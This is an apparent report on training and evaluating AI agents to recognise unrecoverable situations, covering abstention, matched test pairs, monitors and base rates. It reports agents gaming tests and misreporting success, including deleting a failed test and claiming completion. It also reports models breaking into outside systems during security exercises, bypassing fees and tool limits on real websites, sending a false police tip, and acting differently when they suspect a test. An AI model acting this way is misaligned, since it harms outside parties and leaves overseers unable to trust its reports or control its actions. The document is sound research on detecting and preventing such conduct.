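
Granite, the weaker model, abstained more than its incentives justified. When the reward for "I don't know" was 0, it answered about 21 of every 100 questions, getting 15 right and 6 wrong. Those answers would have scored 9 in total, while abstaining on the same questions at a reward of 0.3 each scores only 6.3. Yet at 0.3 it abstained on all of them. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough, but they show that a small change in reward can move a model from never giving up to always giving up.

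### Getting the first declarations

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to declare a situation unrecoverable more often only if the model sometimes does so already. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" on 0.03% of a set of mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning it never did, although abstaining earned a higher reward than a wrong answer. Jha and colleagues got the model to abstain by first fine-tuning it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Wrong answers then fell to 26%, but correct answers also fell, to 35%.

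Lin and colleagues found that agents need a similar first stage of fine-tuning on example judgements. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting whether a run could still succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. With reinforcement learning alone, the model either called everything impossible or exploited the reward by giving invalid answers.

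The same training worked less well elsewhere. On real software bugs, the trained model's judgements were right only 28.9% of the time, and it produced no usable budget estimates for runs that could succeed. Models tested on a different task from the one they were trained on kept 17% to 36% of their reward.

GRPO can also shift the declaration threshold. Suppose an undeclared failure carries a penalty of 1/9, and one of eight attempts declares while the other seven fail. The rewards differ, so even a dead end gives a training signal. The difference is only 1/9, but dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the declaration an advantage of +2.65. If one of the other seven attempts succeeds, the declaration's advantage is only −0.11. On average, groups with one declaration push the model towards declaring whenever its chance of success is below about 25%, although the rewards set the threshold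 at 10%. Dr. GRPO, the version that Mohamadi and colleagues used for their puzzles, omits the division and avoids this distortion.

### Near-identical cases that the agent can save

A detector may learn a superficial sign of failure. If every lost run in its training data contains the message "no backup found", it can score well by looking for that message, but it will make a false declaration when the message appears and a backup exists elsewhere. The training set should therefore include near-identical runs that the agent can still save. In the shop's case, two runs could show the same deleted table and message, but in one of them the hosting company has a copy that the agent could request.

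*HERA* (Luo, Wen et al., 2026) automatically generates pairs of solvable and impossible tasks. It starts with a task that an independent solver has completed, then changes the data, tools or rules so that the same request becomes impossible. One check looks for other ways to complete the changed task, because an overlooked solution would make the "impossible" label wrong. Luo and colleagues used the pairs to improve the software around an agent, including its prompts and control logic, without retraining the model.

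| Version | Stopped correctly on impossible tasks | Completed possible tasks | Got both tasks in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 68.3% | 48.3% |
| Original with an instruction about stopping | 68.3% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Improved with matched pairs | 83.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% |

Across the test's 60 pairs, the instruction led the agent to stop correctly four more times but complete three fewer tasks. Matched pairs improved both results, but the new software roughly doubled the cost of running a typical model.

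Choosing an agent's software only by how well it handles blocked tasks can make the agent worse at possible ones. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, chose software for a customer-service agent this way. On new tasks, the agent still handled only 8 of 32 blocked tasks correctly, while the number of possible tasks it completed fell from 19 to 9 out of 32. When they chose software by its performance on both kinds of task, the agent handled 10 blocked tasks correctly and completed 19 possible ones. The agent tried each task only once, so the difference between 8 and 10 could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between 9 and 19.

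Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, trained a customer-service agent on a mixture of cases in which retrying works, another tool works, or nothing works. They didn't reward correct stopping because they feared that the agent would learn to stop too soon. With tool failures and the standard set of tools, training raised the agent's success rate from 20.1% to 26.4% of tasks, and its success rate without failures stayed at about 64%. A memory of which fixes had worked before raised the success rate with failures to 40.8%. The researchers didn't score correct stopping on the impossible cases, so the results show that the agent recovered from more failures but not whether it became better at recognising unrecoverable ones.

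### Continuing a random share of declared runs

Matched cases can't reveal every false declaration an agent will make in real work. A developer could look for the rest by taking a random sample of the runs the agent declared lost and continuing them in a sandbox, a copy of the environment where the agent can do no real harm. Suppose an agent declares 1,000 runs lost, the developer continues 50, and four succeed. The developer would estimate that 8% of the declared runs, or about 80, would have succeeded. With so few continuations, however, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

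When the developer retrains the detector, each continued run should count 20 times, because it stands for 20 declared runs. This prevents self-fulfilling labels, but only if the continued runs are chosen at random and the sandbox includes every way to recover.

With a threshold of 10%, the agent should declare a run unrecoverable if it has an 8% chance of success, and about one in twelve such runs will succeed if somebody continues them. One success therefore doesn't prove that the agent was wrong to declare. The developer should worry if a group of similar declared runs succeeds more often than the threshold.

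These continuations could also discourage early quitting. If the developer continues a share s of declared runs and charges the agent a fine f whenever one succeeds, the agent should declare only when:

p < (x + k) / (1 + k + s × f)

With x = 0.2 and k = 0, continuing 5% of the runs with a fine of 20 lowers the threshold from 20% to 10%. Such a large, rare fine would make training noisy, so using the continuations only to correct the detector may be more practical.

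### Training the response

An agent can recognise a problem and still respond badly. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues tested an agent on command-line tasks. Before any adjustment, it identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked cases, but it also stopped properly, gave the right reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26.

Some evidence from robotics supports training the response separately. In *FoRe* (2026), a robot succeeded in 76.2% of grasping tasks without retries. Reusing its normal grasping policy for retries raised this to 82.4%, and training that policy further on failed grasps raised it to 87.6%.

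The closest results for language-model agents are about asking for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes training that rewards agents for asking a person well-targeted questions. After training on 120 tasks, agents asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the skill carried over between database work and software engineering.

Models also differ in when they pass a decision to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that the thresholds of two closely related models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, differed by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning brought decisions closer to the best threshold, even for new subjects and costs, but the tests covered only yes-or-no predictions with known costs.

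Training a model to refuse is not enough either. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) made refusal an explicit action and improved safety in most of the models it studied, but one already cautious model became more useful and somewhat less safe. According to the paper, a model's next action also may not follow from its written safety reasoning.

A developer could therefore start some training runs in situations that are already unrecoverable and score only how the agent responds, for example how promptly it tells the shop's owner. The same training should include similar runs that the agent can still save, or the agent may learn to start containing damage whenever it sees an error.

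### The agent or a separate monitor

Unlike a monitor, the agent can look for missing evidence, for example by asking the hosting company about backups. Its own judgement can also save computing time. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run as soon as the model called it impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

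The reasoning that led an agent into trouble may also affect its judgement of whether it can recover. In failed runs, the models that Lin and colleagues tested still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a small model that tracks its own chance of success and passes difficult work to a stronger one. The benefit depends on how accurately the small model estimates that chance.

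A monitor's threshold is easier to change. If the monitor predicts probabilities, the developer can set a different threshold for each task without retraining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty produces only one threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues tried stating the penalty in the prompt during training so that one model could adapt to different penalties, but its behaviour changed only slightly.

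A monitor can also keep an agent from learning from its mistakes. Thananjeyan and colleagues used a recovery policy that replaced a robot's unsafe actions with safe ones. If the robot had learned only from the safe actions, it might have kept proposing unsafe ones, so they recorded each outcome as the result of the action the robot had originally proposed. A developer could do the same for a language-model agent by recording a block as the result of the command the agent proposed.

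For now, it is probably best to use both the agent's own estimate of whether the situation is recoverable and a separately trained monitor. The agent should report its estimate with the evidence for it, and the monitor should be able to pause the run if its own estimate differs. The developer should keep the monitor's alarms out of the agent's reward, because an agent penalised for alarms can gain by making a failing run look healthy.

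## How should recognition be evaluated?

Developers can't use the task's success rate to check whether an agent has learned to recognise unrecoverable situations. For example, if a shop's customer records are permanently lost, an honest agent fails the task just as a dishonest one does. An agent that invents customers may even pass if the grader checks only that the tables contain records.

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety evaluation measures how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm, not what it can do. A test of recognition has to measure both, because an agent can recognise that it is stuck and still respond badly, as Chen, Hayashi and colleagues found with their command-line agent.

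### Six separate measures

An agent can do well on any one of these measures without being any good at recognition.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Who else would score well |
|---|---|---|
| Missed unrecoverable states | Share of lost runs that the agent doesn't declare lost | An agent that declares every run lost |
| False declarations | Share of recoverable runs that it declares lost | An agent that never declares |
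| Lead time | Steps from the first warning to the point of no return | An agent that warns at step 1 of every run |
| Calibration | Gap between the reported and the measured chance of success | An agent that always reports its average success rate |
| Harm after recognition | Damage beyond that of the least harmful option | An agent that declares only once the damage is complete |
| Truth of the report | Share of the agent's claims that match the log | An agent that reports almost nothing |

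Evaluators should count harm from the moment the run became unrecoverable, even if the agent noticed later, and should mark down the agent's report for leaving out anything important.

A warning is useful only before the point of no return, while the run is still recoverable. The test must therefore accept both warnings that a run is in danger and declarations that it is lost. Otherwise, every useful warning counts as a false declaration. Average lead time can also mislead. Suppose one agent warns 20 steps ahead in two of ten failing runs, and another warns eight steps ahead in nine of ten. The first has the longer average, but if people need five steps to respond, the second is much better because it gives them enough notice in nine runs instead of two.

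To check calibration, a developer can continue copies of a run to measure the true chance of success, v, and compare it with the agent's estimate, p. The expected squared error of the estimate has two parts:

expected squared error = (p − v)² + v(1 − v)

If the agent reports a 5% chance and the true chance is 25%, its expected squared error is the sum of 0.04 from the agent's mistake and 0.1875 from chance in how the run turns out. But good calibration doesn't prove that an agent can recognise an unrecoverable situation. The larger agent that Shen and colleagues studied solved 68% of its attempts, so a forecast of 68% at the start of every run would have been right on average without distinguishing one task from another.

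Avoiding false alarms and locating a failure are also different abilities. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 40 runs as a human annotator would. It marked no mistakes in the ten successful runs, but when the researchers tested 12 of the steps it had marked as mistakes in other runs, they found that the agent's chance of success had not fallen at 9 of them.

To assess harm, a grader needs to inspect what the agent left behind. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and permissions between tasks, proposes scoring an agent on the changes it makes to stored data and its obligations to repair them, as well as on its answers. In the shop's case, the grader would compare the tables, backups and sent messages with what the least harmful response would have left.

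The grader also can't rely on the agent's own account. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the integration tests, even though its reasoning mentioned the deletion.

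### Scenarios that look alike

If the lost runs and the recoverable runs come from different tasks, an agent can score well just by identifying the hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.786 on new coding tasks from the problem statement alone. It could do no better than chance at distinguishing two scenarios with the same problem statement.

A developer could build such a pair as follows:

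1. Save the environment of a run just after something has gone wrong.
2. Make two copies with the same request, history, error message and number of steps left.
3. Change one fact that decides whether a way back exists, such as whether last night's backup is complete.
4. Make sure that the agent can discover this fact through a safe check.
5. Recover the first copy to prove that it is possible, and look for overlooked ways to recover the second.
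6. Run the agent many times on each copy, with no memory of the other.

Without the safe check in step 4, a sensible agent would respond the same way to both copies, and the test would penalise it for bad luck. The search in step 5 matters because designers make mistakes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had a language model rewrite coding tasks to make them impossible. In their set based on SWE-bench, they removed 8.8% of one kind of rewritten task and 3.4% of another because those tasks could be passed with the original solution or with no change at all.

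The pairs should differ in more than whether a backup exists, or the agent may simply learn to look for backups.

| What differs | First scenario | Right response | Second scenario | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup | Complete | Restore the records | Empty | Report the loss and protect the disk |
| The hosting company | Holds a copy | Ask the company and pass on its answer | Holds no copy | Ask the company and pass on its answer |
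| The cost of stopping | The shop is closed | Pause and call the owner | Orders are still going out | Block the shipping labels, then call the owner |
| The steps left | Enough to finish | Finish the repair | Too few to finish | Hand over the half-finished repair |

Only a person can recover the records from the hosting company's copy, so an agent would be right to say "I can't restore the records" but wrong to say "the records are gone." The PocketOS agent was in this position after the deletion. To score this case correctly, a test needs a third answer besides "recoverable" and "unrecoverable", which is that somebody else may be able to help. The test can use a scripted support desk that replies after a delay, then check whether the agent described the situation accurately and left the disk alone while it waited.

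In the third pair, an agent that always stops does well when the shop is closed, but it should lose marks for the avoidable harm when parcels are going out, even though it recognised the problem.

For pairs that call for different responses, the developer should also count how often the agent gets both scenarios right. An agent that reacts only to the error message will treat both scenarios alike, which gives it 50% accuracy but no correct pairs. An agent that guesses at random on each scenario would get both right in 25% of pairs.

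### When unrecoverable runs are rare

Suppose an agent takes a test with 100 unrecoverable and 100 recoverable cases. It declares 90 of the unrecoverable cases lost, but also 40 of the recoverable ones. It is right about 90 unrecoverable and 60 recoverable cases, or 150 of 200, so its accuracy is 75%.

In real work, far fewer than half of all runs are likely to be unrecoverable. If the share is 2%, the same agent would produce these results in 10,000 runs:

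| | Declared lost | Not declared lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Recoverable | 3,920 | 5,880 | 9,800 |
| Total | 4,100 | 5,900 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 4,100 declarations are right, or about 4%. If b is the share of unrecoverable runs, h the share of them that the agent declares lost, and f the share of recoverable runs that it declares lost, then:

share of declarations that are right = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

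Catching every unrecoverable run would raise the share of declarations that are right only from 4.4% to 4.9%. Reducing false declarations helps much more, but the false declaration rate f would have to fall from 40% to about 1.8% for half of the declarations to be right. A test with 100 recoverable cases is too small to confirm a rate that low, because an agent that made no false declarations in the test could still have a true rate of 3%. Confirming it would take 162 recoverable cases with no false declarations.

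Accuracy is even less useful here than on the balanced test. The agent would be right in about 61% of the 10,000 runs, while an agent that never declared a run unrecoverable would be right in 98%.

The share b has to be measured in real use, for example by continuing a random sample of runs. It also depends on when the software has the agent check whether a run is recoverable. If the agent checks only after a serious error, and one in five of those runs is unrecoverable, 36% of the same agent's declarations will be right. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false declaration. An agent with a 1% chance of a false declaration at each of 20 independent checks will wrongly declare 18% of recoverable runs lost.

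How much this matters depends on what a declaration triggers. Making 22 false declarations for each correct one may be tolerable if a declaration only pauses the run for a quick look. But if it ends the run, the agent gives up 3,920 recoverable runs to stop 180 lost ones. The test should therefore let declarations take effect. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study in which a critic predicted failures well but could still lower an agent's success rate, because its interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

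### Tests with impossible tasks

No existing evaluation covers all six measures, but several cover one or two. ImpossibleBench changes a coding task's tests so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions may require a function to return 2 while the altered test expects 3. Zhong and colleagues tell the agent to follow the instructions, to stop if it finds a flawed test, and not to modify the tests. Any agent that passes must have cheated, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

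GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one version based on SWE-bench and 76% in another. On shorter programming problems, its cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with an instruction to stop and explain the flaw.

Zhong and colleagues also let agents end a run by sending a short message that flagged the task for a person. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Success on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly, which suggests that the agents rarely used the option to quit tasks they could have solved. A developer should run a recognition test both with and without such an option, since an agent that stops when invited to may not stop unprompted.

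The basic version of ImpossibleBench tests restraint but not recognition, because an agent that fails without ever noticing the contradiction still gets a perfect cheating rate of 0%. The version that gives the agent a way out tests both. Neither version scores honesty, although the recorded runs are useful for studying it. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 justified code that contradicted its instructions as "backward compatibility", and the model monitoring for cheating was misled by this justification. Such monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on the SWE-bench tasks.

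The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so their cheating rates may not apply to current ones. The tasks are also recoverable in one sense, because the agent can still write the correct function and report the faulty test.

Some benchmarks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, such as OSWorld, include infeasible tasks, for example a request to use a feature the program lacks. The agent earns credit by saying the task is infeasible. These tasks test recognition directly, and the benchmark's ordinary tasks can reveal false declarations if the developer reports the two results separately. But the infeasible tasks can't test lead time, because they are impossible from the start, and they are a weak test of restraint if the agent has nothing valuable to damage.

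### Tests for destructive actions

Developers also test their models for destructive behaviour and publish results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's rate of destructive behaviour in coding sessions as 18–25%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, was 40–48%. In these tests, the model continued from text that the testers had supplied, so the rates don't measure how often it would begin behaving destructively by itself.

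These tests measure restraint, so an agent that destroys nothing will pass, even if it never notices a problem or refuses to do anything at all. A matched scenario in which the agent should delete something, such as a temporary table that the owner wants gone, would expose the agent that always refuses.

A newer test from Anthropic comes closer to an unrecoverable situation. In September 2026 the company published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. These were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted behaviour this severe, partly because none of its security exercises had combined a task that had no permitted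 solution with mixed signs about whether the setting was real or simulated.

Anthropic has since added such an exercise, in which the only way to get the secret is to attack a system outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The exercise mainly tests restraint, because a model can recognise that no permitted solution exists and attack anyway.

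An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task, so a test scenario without a working way to stop may measure the lack of an exit as much as the model's judgement. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record. A single run would have made this model look much safer than it was.

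### Unintended actions on real websites

Evidence from outside constructed tests is less tidy but harder to dismiss as artificial. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the actions of Claude models into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
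- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

In most of these cases Claude, like the PocketOS agent, worked around a restriction instead of stopping. When data was behind a fee, for example, Claude could have reported what it needed and let a person decide.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents. It told the agencies and briefed the White House.

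One case was also a failure of honesty. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, which it could not have done.

These cases are evidence about restraint. They show that models have worked around obstacles on real systems, but a collection of examples can't show how often. They also don't show whether Claude recognised that it had run out of permitted options, because it could have worked around a restriction with or without realising this.

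Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but it also means more tests will run in imitations of the web, which a model may recognise as imitations.

### Models that notice the test

OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or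 even of whether it made the model look safer or less safe.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, which is close to what a recognition test measures. All six of their models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

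Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. An agent that thinks its persistence is being tested may push past an obstacle that would stop it in ordinary work.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. During its security incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic reran parts of the record with clearer signs that the systems were real, but the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous, so its stated belief may have been more of an excuse than a cause. In the later simulated tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is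 cautious about what the 30% rate implies for real systems.

Test awareness therefore makes these results less reliable, and it's unclear which way to correct them. Paired scenarios give some protection, because an agent that guesses the test rewards stopping will stop in both and get one wrong. They don't help if the agent checks backups more carefully in tests than in real use. A developer can look for effects of test awareness by running the same pairs and telling the agent either the test's real objective, a wrong one or nothing. If the results change a lot, the score depends partly on what the agent thinks the test is for.

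Tests can also draw on real use. OpenAI paused the internal use of a long-running model after a series of incidents and turned the observed failures into evaluations. It found that when the model did better on these evaluations, it also behaved more safely once it was back in use. In another method, Deployment Simulation, OpenAI has the model under test continue the beginnings of real conversations. OpenAI registered its predictions for how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour before comparing them with actual use, and it reports that the realistic context seems to significantly reduce the model's awareness of being tested. But the method covers only risks that are common enough to appear in current traffic, so a developer would still have to construct scenarios for the rarest unrecoverable states.
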